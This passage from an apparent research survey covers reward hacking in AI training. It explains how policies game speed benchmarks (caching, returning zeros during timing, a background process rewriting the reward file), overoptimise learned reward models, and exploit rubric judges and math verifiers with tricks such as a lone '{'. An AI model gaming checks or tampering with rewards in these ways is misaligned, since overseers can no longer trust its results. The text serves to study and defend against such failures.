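Many benchmarks combine a correctness check, or *gate*, with a speed threshold. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, published a recent example in November 2026. Their benchmark has 69 software projects, each with 5 to 15 steps, and 18 of the projects ask the agent to speed up an existing library without changing its output, apart from small tolerances in two of them. The reward for each step in those 18 projects is

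r = c × v.

The correctness term c is 1 if the library's outputs pass the check and 0 otherwise. The speed term v is 1 if the average speed-up exceeds that of a reference solution and 0 otherwise. The reward is the product of the two terms, so fast but wrong code earns nothing. If the reward were their sum, a program that instantly returned an empty result could still earn half of the maximum.

The correctness term fails when wrong code passes the check. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel passed because the tests contained no negative numbers, and the exploit linked to Sakana passed because the right answer was still in memory.

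The speed term can be wrong even when every output is correct. During development, Zeng and colleagues attacked their own benchmark and found that a cache made one encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. They fixed this by changing the input on every timed call. They also test correctness and speed on different inputs, so a function can't reuse answers it stored during the correctness check.

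The product can also fail if the two terms describe different behaviour. A kernel that computes properly during the check and returns zeros during timing earns c = 1 and v = 1, even though it was never both correct and fast at once. An agent that can change the final score can bypass both terms. In another of Zeng and colleagues' projects, a background process rewrote the file that held the reward. These were deliberate attacks on early versions of the benchmark, so they don't show how often models would try them.

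A threshold limits how much a single exploit is worth. Suppose a model matches the baseline on 99 of a benchmark's 100 problems and gets a false speed-up of 374× on the other. The average speed-up is then 4.73×. The geometric mean, which multiplies the speed-ups and takes the hundredth root, is only 1.06×. If the benchmark counts problems that pass a threshold, the exploit adds one problem, just as a modest real improvement would. Zeng and colleagues use a geometric mean within each step, but one false result can still raise it a lot when there are few functions. With five functions, a 194× result on one and no change in the others gives a mean of about 2.9×.

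Zeng and colleagues found that 94.3% of optimisation attempts produced correct outputs, and that 88.2% of the unsuccessful attempts were correct but too slow. If developers trained a model on this reward, most of the potential gains, real or false, would come from the speed term.

Both terms can also be accurate when the agent hasn't done the work. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports six kinds of reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Some programs called the existing library operation instead of implementing a new kernel, and others defined a kernel but never ran it. A program that only calls the baseline should be no faster than it, so a speedup threshold above 1× should reject the program. It could still pass if the baseline runs in a slower mode, as PyTorch did in the original KernelBench.

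Zeng and colleagues removed the optimised code from each library and blocked network access so that agents could not reuse it. A model might still remember the code from its training data, so for one library they checked what share of the agents' new lines appeared word for word in the original source. The median was 9%, which suggests that the agents wrote most of the code themselves, although the check would miss copied code that had been renamed or reformatted.

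## Learned reward models and AI judges: how optimisation breaks them

Developers can't write a test suite for goals such as a helpful answer or a clear explanation, so they fit a model to human judgements, or ask an existing language model to act as judge, and use the resulting score as the reward.

### From comparisons to a drifting policy

The reward model in RLHF gives each response a score r. Engineers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring the first response in a pair to the second is

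1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

and adjust the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means that the first response should win about 88% of the time. After fitting, the engineers freeze the reward model and train the policy to raise its score.

The comparisons cover only the kinds of responses that people saw. Suppose these ran from 50 to 300 words, and people usually preferred longer responses because these left less out. A reward model that adds a point for every 100 words would predict those choices well. It would also give 20 points to a rambling answer of 2,000 words, a length that nobody judged. Training pushes the policy towards longer answers, and the further they go beyond 300 words, the less the score reflects quality.

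A policy can also drift towards the errors of an exact metric, as it did in Moya and colleagues' digit task. But a program that compares a final number with an answer key applies the same rule to every response, whereas a fitted model has to extrapolate to unfamiliar ones. Extrapolation adds error, which tends to grow as the policy's responses become less like the model's training data.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

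*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this decline as a function of how far the policy had moved. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* from the starting policy π₀ to the optimised policy π,

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. If a policy used some phrase in 1% of its responses at first and now uses it in 50%, with no other change, the KL divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

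The experiments used two kinds of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This involves no training of the policy, and its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

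R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the later loss. Each method has its own coefficients, and R is zero for the starting policy. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This is at d = α/(2β), where the true reward is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5:

| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
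|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

If β were 0.4, the peak would come at 12 responses, with a true reward of about 0.63. At 60,000 responses the true reward would be −0.84, well below the starting policy's. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so larger reward models withstood more optimisation. The paper attributes the β term mainly to responses moving outside the reward model's training data. The reward model's score kept rising throughout, so a developer watching only that score would have seen no peak.

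The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. Reinforcement learning took much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the policy and to make it worse, so the same KL divergence can mean very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

The "true" reward in these experiments was itself a learned model. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 comparisons instead, most of which were used to train the smaller reward models. The curves therefore show how the scores of a small reward model diverge from those of a larger one under optimisation. They don't measure any difference between the larger model's scores and human preferences.

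The 2022 experiments also found no neat law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the policy may use, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The best of M draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log M) standard deviations above the average, and comparisons can't identify a response better than the best one they cover. Once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further optimisation.

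Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000, which would raise the gain by only about 40% if it were exactly proportional to √log M. The formula fitted well, but for the smallest reward model plain log M fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the square root.

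This theory explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses. The proof that the gain is attainable uses the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, and optimising that estimate harder never lowers the average true reward. Quality can fall only if the reward model is a worse estimate than the comparisons allow. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines at high KL divergence in direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

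### How rare, enormous errors defeat a KL penalty

Developers use the KL penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose that under the starting policy, the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. An error above 10,000 then occurs once in a trillion responses. A new policy could produce such a response once in every 1,000 and otherwise behave exactly as before. Its average reward would rise by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

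If the errors are larger and rarer still, a policy can exploit them with even less KL divergence from the starting policy. When the errors have a heavy tail, then for any average reward, some policy reaches it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero while being no more useful than the starting policy. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. If the starting policy produces the high-reward response once in a trillion attempts, sampling is unlikely to find it.

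Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. For one with 7 billion parameters, the scores of 16,000 responses written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If the language model had used the best of these sequences in 1% of its responses, its average score would have risen by less than 0.03 points, and its KL divergence from the original model would have increased by about 13 nats. This is reasonably good evidence against an easy exploit of this kind, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

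Thin-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that, under both conditions, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. The falling curves of 2022 contradict this prediction, which suggests that errors and quality were related in those reward models. For example, if only mediocre responses receive inflated scores, the highest-scoring responses will be mediocre, however thin the tail.

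Like a pass/fail test, a learned score between 0 and 1 has a maximum, so it can't produce the enormous errors the theorem requires.

### Judges with a checklist

Rubric scores have such a ceiling, but policies still game them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same responses with the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

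On responses from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger judge agreed on 92% in both subjects. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three panel members rejected:

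| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini did not change during training, so the rise came from changes in the policy's responses. Some of the rise may have occurred because the policy had fewer real improvements left to make, so wrong credits made up a larger share of the new ones. But quality also fell on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

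The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Both sometimes marked a two-part criterion as met when the response satisfied only one part, inferred a claim that the response never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The pattern under GPT-4o-mini also held for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The study's main weaknesses are that each configuration had only one run and that the panel consists of language models, which may miss the same errors as the judges.

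A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, panel members using the rubric preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts. When the same members judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

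About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. So the policy wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones. As in the empty-list problem, the rubrics omitted part of the goal, so even a judge that applied them with perfect accuracy would have rewarded these responses.

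### Which flaw a policy finds

Real judges have many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by introducing known biases. In their testbed, CHERRL, one judge scores a response against a rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The researchers can then track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

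They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of these four biases on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It never learned to use blessings on the instruction dataset or the fixed format on the health dataset.

Wang and colleagues found that a policy discovers a bias toward a feature sooner if the feature tends to accompany good work. They measured this association over the first 60 steps by dividing the odds that a successful response had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. On the health questions, this ratio was 1.02 for blessings, which the policy began to exploit at step 68, and 0.57 for self-praise, which it began to exploit at step 460. Ordinary training on the task tends to make a feature of good responses more common,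 which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus for it.

After the onset, exploitation usually spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format, which the untrained model could produce only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Six runs with one small model are weak evidence for a general rule, but they suggest that a policy can find a bias early and still exploit it slowly if the behaviour is hard to produce.

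Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's existing flaws a policy would exploit. Some judges of mathematical answers accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. A policy can learn such a trick only if it sometimes produces the pattern and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's *exposure* as

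exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those accepted.

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and gets past the judge half the time will succeed in about 5 responses per step on average. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of responses and gets past the judge 90% of the time will succeed in about 1. The first is the more likely exploit, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

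Fourteen patterns were measured with seven judges before training. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those 12. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. In six further runs with only two planted patterns each, predictions recorded before training were correct every time about which pattern would be exploited first.

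These successes depended on help from the researchers. The untrained policy produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples of them. Without this fine-tuning, the policy exploited nothing within 300 training steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted trick was often the only rewarded response in its group and so received a large relative score.

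Exposure did not predict what happened next. In several runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often replaced the first. Removing the most exposed flaw may therefore just let another take its place. The formula does not assume that the judge is a learned model.

### OpenAI's goblins

A judge can have biases that few people would think to check for, such as a preference for mentions of goblins. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was supposed to be playful. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

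OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. Rogero says this reward came from a reward model, while OpenAI calls it a "reward signal" and does not explain how it was computed. The case fits a learned reward well, because creature metaphors are a plausible sign of playfulness and no designer would have asked for them specifically.

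The habit also spread beyond the personality that the reward was meant for. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop made this worse, because developers reused some model outputs as training examples for later models. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never offered the personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, which shows that a frozen reward model can have effects that last after developers stop using it.

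### Gradual decline or sudden discovery?

The 2022 curves suggest that learned rewards fail gradually, whereas an agent either knows about a bug in a program or doesn't. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The goblins also appeared gradually, over several generations of models.

Other evidence points the other way. In CHERRL, a policy could ignore a bias for hundreds of steps and then adopt it quickly. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained models of three sizes with a method that rewards varied outputs instead of penalising distance from the starting model. At similar KL divergences, the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely, but the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models did not immediately collapse. A developer could not have used the results for one of these models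 to choose a safe KL divergence for another.

The exploitation of a flawed program can sometimes be predicted. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied reinforcement learning on programming tasks with known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses cheat. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training set-ups, with a relative error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each new set-up had an error of 23.5%, because the onset varied widely between repeated runs.

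Deng and colleagues also found that a model that cheats more often before training doesn't necessarily reach the onset sooner. The order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task all affected the timing. Lyu and colleagues held most of these settings fixed, which may be why their simpler formula predicted the timing so well.

Whether the failure is gradual or sudden seems to depend more on the flaw than on whether the scorer is learned. A reward model that slightly overvalues length gives the policy a little more reward for each extra sentence, so quality can decline gradually. A judge that accepts "{" gives full reward for a single trick, just as a test suite does when an agent disables it. Learned rewards often have both kinds of flaw. Exact metrics can also fail gradually, as with the sufficiency formula that kept rewarding explanations for citing more features.

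No experiment here compares the two kinds of scorer on the same task with equally serious flaws, so the evidence doesn't show which is more predictable overall. The successful forecasts also concern flaws the researchers already knew about. Before training, a programmer can at least read a checker's code to look for other flaws. A reward model's weaknesses are much harder to find by inspection, and OpenAI traced the goblins to their source only after several models had begun mentioning them repeatedly.

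## Experiments that train on both kinds of reward

A direct comparison of the two kinds of reward requires training one policy on a score computed by a program and another on a learned reward, then evaluating both on the same task by the same standard. The 2022 overoptimisation curves used only learned rewards, and both arms of Zhang's training study used test suites, so neither makes this comparison. The earliest direct comparisons come from video games, where the game's score can serve as the standard.

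### Game scores and learned rewards in Atari

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks. Some agents received the true reward, which in Atari was the game score. Others learned only from a reward model fitted to comparisons between pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The comparisons came either from people or from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. New comparisons arrived throughout training, so the reward model kept adapting to the agent's behaviour.

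On the robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, and training with 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave better guidance because it credited behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Human feedback had a similar advantage in the racing game Enduro, where an agent making random moves seldom passes another car. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their feedback outperformed one trained on the game score with a similar algorithm. An agent trained on the score with a different algorithm did about as well as the one trained on human feedback.

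The learned reward was less successful elsewhere. In Space Invaders and Breakout, even agents trained on simulated comparisons never matched those trained on the game score. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended the method to nine games and started the agents off with demonstrations by an expert player. With simulated comparisons, the learned reward led to higher scores in two games and lower scores in the other seven. The table shows both games with higher scores and four of those with lower scores.

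| Game | Average score, trained on learned reward | Average score, trained on game score |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues warn that these results are not directly comparable because the agents received different amounts of information about reward. Comparisons between clips covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, while the other agents saw the game score at every step. Comparisons also omit how much better one clip is than another, so the agent gets the same feedback when a 10-point clip loses to an 11-point clip as when it loses to a 100-point clip.

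The clearest exploitation came from a separate test in which Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the reward model's score rose while the game score fell sharply. The model's predictions were fairly accurate over long stretches of play but imprecise about exactly when the agent earned points. That would explain why the Hero agent kept firing shots that narrowly missed a spider.

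When comparisons continued during training, the judge could mark an exploit as bad as soon as it became common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in Pong, where an agent given comparisons only from the start of training sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

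Like a frozen reward model, a game's scoring rule doesn't change when an agent finds a bug. Some of these findings about learned rewards may therefore apply to any scorer that stays fixed while the policy improves.

Both papers also treat the game score as the truth, so by definition an agent trained on it can't game it. The experiments measure how well a learned reward copies an exact one, and they count a disagreement as an error even if the person wanted something different. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judge penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

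### DeepSeek's choice of rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model to reason. For mathematics, code and logic, programs rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. The team decided against learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation. A first version, R1-Zero, trained on the rule-based reward for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

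No program could check whether a general answer was helpful, so the team fitted a reward model to 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair four times, in randomised order. The team kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of the winning and losing responses. Despite these precautions, training on this reward model raised the reward while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The last stage of training had 1,700 steps, and the team used preference-based rewards only in the final 400. With that limit, the stage raised the model's Codeforces rating from 1,746 to 2,029.

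This is useful evidence from a large training run, but it is a weak comparison of the two kinds of reward because the tasks differed as well as the scorers. Programs scored the reasoning tasks, while the reward model scored general questions. The drop in Codeforces performance also doesn't prove that the answers had become less helpful, because training on one kind of task can reduce skill at another even if the reward is accurate.

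The rule-based reward also had a gap. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made the reasoning hard to read, but the reward did not penalize this when the final answer was right. For the next version, the team added another hand-written reward, based on the proportion of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance. *DeepSeek-R1* nonetheless concludes that model-assigned rewards become easier to exploit as training progresses, and that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing.

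### Checking mathematics with rules and models

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same set of problems with several verifiers. Some runs used only a rule-based checker, which rarely accepts wrong answers but rejects some correct ones. Others added a language model after it.

The best result came from adding a small reasoning model that had not been specially trained as a verifier. The policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 with the rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer. Here a learned component improved on an exact metric by identifying correct answers that the rules had missed.

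Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same small model to check answers. Its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% on a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected. But it did worse as a source of reward. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply while the reward according to GPT-4o, which served as the standard, fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce outputs such as a lone "{" or long gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The best checkpoint from this run scored only 55.6.

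The same verifier was more harmful on two other datasets. The table also includes general-verifier, a published model that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. Both models ran after the rule-based check.

| Training problems | Rules alone | With Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier | With general-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
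| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

The first two rows are averages over mathematics benchmarks, and the last is the score on difficult science questions. On the science questions, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's after only about 200 steps, and the policy ended slightly below the 36.4 it had scored before training. But general-verifier did better than the rules on all three datasets, so fine-tuning a verifier does not always make it a bad source of reward.

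GPT-4o is also a model, which would be a concern if it made similar mistakes to the verifiers. However, it agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 ordinary answers, and the exploits were crude enough to be clearly wrong.

Huang and colleagues found one learned verifier that resisted gaming throughout a training run. It was *discriminative*, meaning it gave a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. In tests with six representative kinds of trick, the verifier accepted wrong answers at most 1.1% of the time. A smaller discriminative verifier was about as hard to fool, so size probably doesn't explain the resistance. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives deceptive answers more opportunity to affect the verdict.

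It is harder to explain why the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier but not the untuned one. In the same tests, the untuned verifier accepted empty symbols such as "{" 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned verifier. For gibberish, the rates were 20.8% and 10.6%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to exploit the untuned verifier, yet the same starting policy found both tricks when it trained with the fine-tuned one. Chance and the prompts may have contributed. The prompts for fine-tuned verifiers included the original question, while in the static tests those for untuned verifiers included only the two answers and an instruction to reject random strings.

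### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact standard

Arunkumar and colleagues did not need a model as the standard. Their access-control policies use ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of a message. These features allow 124,416 combinations, few enough for a program to record the decision in every one.

A *minimal sufficient reason* is a set of features that is enough to settle a decision, but would not be if any feature were removed. Suppose a policy blocks every message that carries credentials to a public website. The credentials and the public destination together form a minimal sufficient reason for blocking such a message. The sender's role is irrelevant unless it appears in another minimal sufficient reason.

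The true reward combines precision P, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, with recall R, the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. Leaving aside penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision, it is

2PR / (P + R).

The padded explanation, which got a perfect score under the sufficiency formula, cited eight features when only three mattered. It has P = 3/8 and R = 1, so its true reward is about 0.55.

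Arunkumar and colleagues damaged the true reward in seven ways and trained a policy on each resulting verifier for 150 steps. They also measured two properties of the verifiers on prepared explanations, without using a policy. The first is *selection error*, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards. A tie counts as half an error, so guessing would give 0.5. The second is whether a verifier's scores are too high on average (*optimistic*) or too low (*pessimistic*).

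The training method, like GRPO, depends on relative scores, so errors in how a verifier ranks attempts matter much more than errors in the overall level of its scores. For example, a verifier that halves every score is pessimistic, but it has a selection error of zero and would favour exactly the same attempts as the true reward.

In the table, a positive average error means that the verifier scored too high on average. All the policies started with a true reward of 0.731. Where the table lists two final values, they come from two runs.

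| Verifier | Selection error | Average error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency formula | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Only checks the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
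| Can't tell related features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| AI judge reads the explanation | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The recall formula, also hand-written, led to the same padding as the sufficiency formula. Its reported score ended at 0.974, while the true reward was 0.692.

The check on the decision failed differently, because nearly every explanation stated the right decision. All the attempts in a group therefore usually earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. The true reward drifted slightly downwards.

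Random misreading did about as much harm as the sufficiency formula. With a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, the verifier misreads at least one in about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). This is a much larger disturbance than the flipped pass/fail results that Plesner and colleagues' models tolerated. But the misreading verifier's score was below the true reward, so it would not have given a developer false confidence.

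The AI judge did no measurable harm, but it replaced only the program that identifies which features an explanation cites. A fixed formula then compared those features with the true reasons, so the judge did not rate the explanation itself. The result also comes from a single run, and it provides little evidence about judges that grade whole answers.

The judge's optimism also depended on which outputs were used to measure it. At the start of training, it gave the policy's own explanations an average score of 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731, and Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected gaming. It scored the prepared explanations slightly too low. The judge's modest selection error predicted the outcome better than its optimism did.

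### What failed to replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to their original runs:

damage ≈ β · s · u.

Damage is the true reward lost compared with training on the exact reward, s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps that provided any signal. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the formula gives a loss of 0.207, compared with an actual loss of 0.204.

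The researchers fitted the formula after the runs had finished, so this close agreement is less impressive than it looks. When they repeated the experiments with different software, two base models and various training settings, the constants fell to 0.565 and 0.175. The loss from the sufficiency formula was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Random misreading at 15% caused a loss of less than 0.02 in the repeat runs.

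Optimistic verifiers still did more damage for a given selection error, but the size of the difference was uncertain, and the ratio between the two constants could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10.5. Arunkumar and colleagues found that neither the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision nor more training explained the smaller losses.

One prediction made in advance did hold. With a weak starting model, the sufficiency formula caused a loss of only 0.017, indistinguishable from zero. Longer preparation before reinforcement learning made the model more competent, and the loss rose to 0.087. A policy may need some skill at the task before it can exploit a flawed reward, although in the other model the damage did not rise steadily with competence.

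Even a score that a program computes exactly from the true reasons is only a proxy for a good explanation. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the original models on five real access-control policies that were not in the training data. The model trained on the sufficiency formula cited almost every feature, yet it had the highest average score on the measure that combines precision and recall, 0.779. Models trained on the exact reward scored 0.740 and 0.745. The differences were within the margin of error, but the padding did not show in the average at all.

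### Why the two recent studies seem to disagree

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the policy gamed a learned verifier but not the rules. Arunkumar and colleagues found the reverse, with the policy gaming hand-written formulas but not the AI judge.

The run with the AI judge involved far less training. It sampled eight explanations per step for 150 steps, or 1,200 in all. Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems in every iteration, or about 3.7 million by iteration 450. If a policy produces a trick once in 10,000 responses, we would expect about 0.12 occurrences in the shorter run and about 370 in the longer one. The AI judge may have had flaws that didn't show up because the run sampled too few responses.

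A verifier that accepts "{" gives full reward to an answer with no content, but the AI judge would have given the same answer little reward because it cites no features. To cheat the judge, a policy would have had to get it to list the right features without naming them itself. Padding would not have helped, because the formula penalised irrelevant features.

Padding was also much easier to find than the single-bracket exploit. At the start of training, the explanations cited five or six features on average and the number varied, so the sufficiency formula could reward longer lists from the beginning. A mathematics model rarely answers with a single bracket, so finding that exploit took a long search or some luck.

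The programs in the two studies also made opposite mistakes. Huang and colleagues' rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, so the policy had very little to exploit, while the sufficiency formula gave top scores to bad explanations that the policy could easily write.

### What else changes with the scorer

None of these experiments changed only whether the reward was learned. Other differences could account for part or all of the results:

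- **Error rate.** Adding the untuned verifier to the rules also increased the number of correct answers that earned a reward.
- **Direction of error.** Some verifiers mostly rejected good work, while others accepted bad work.
- **Granularity.** A pass/fail reward can stop providing a signal once every attempt passes, whereas a score with many levels can keep rewarding small changes, including bad ones.
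- **Amount and timing of feedback.** The Atari reward models learned from a small sample of play, and some continued to learn during training while others did not.
- **Task.** DeepSeek used rules where answers were easy to check and a reward model where they weren't.

Arunkumar and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with some of these factors matched. The AI judge had a selection error of 0.090 and was slightly pessimistic on the prepared explanations. The program with a missing rule (0.066) and a version of the misreading verifier with a 5% error rate (0.080) had similar profiles. Training with the judge ended at a true reward of 0.865, compared with 0.875 and 0.840 for the missing rule and 0.821 for the misreading, so the learned verifier did about as well as the two programs. But all three verifiers did little harm in these short runs, so the comparison can't show whether policies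 would game a learned verifier and a program equally often if both had errors worth exploiting.

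## How often models game, and what in their training raises the rate

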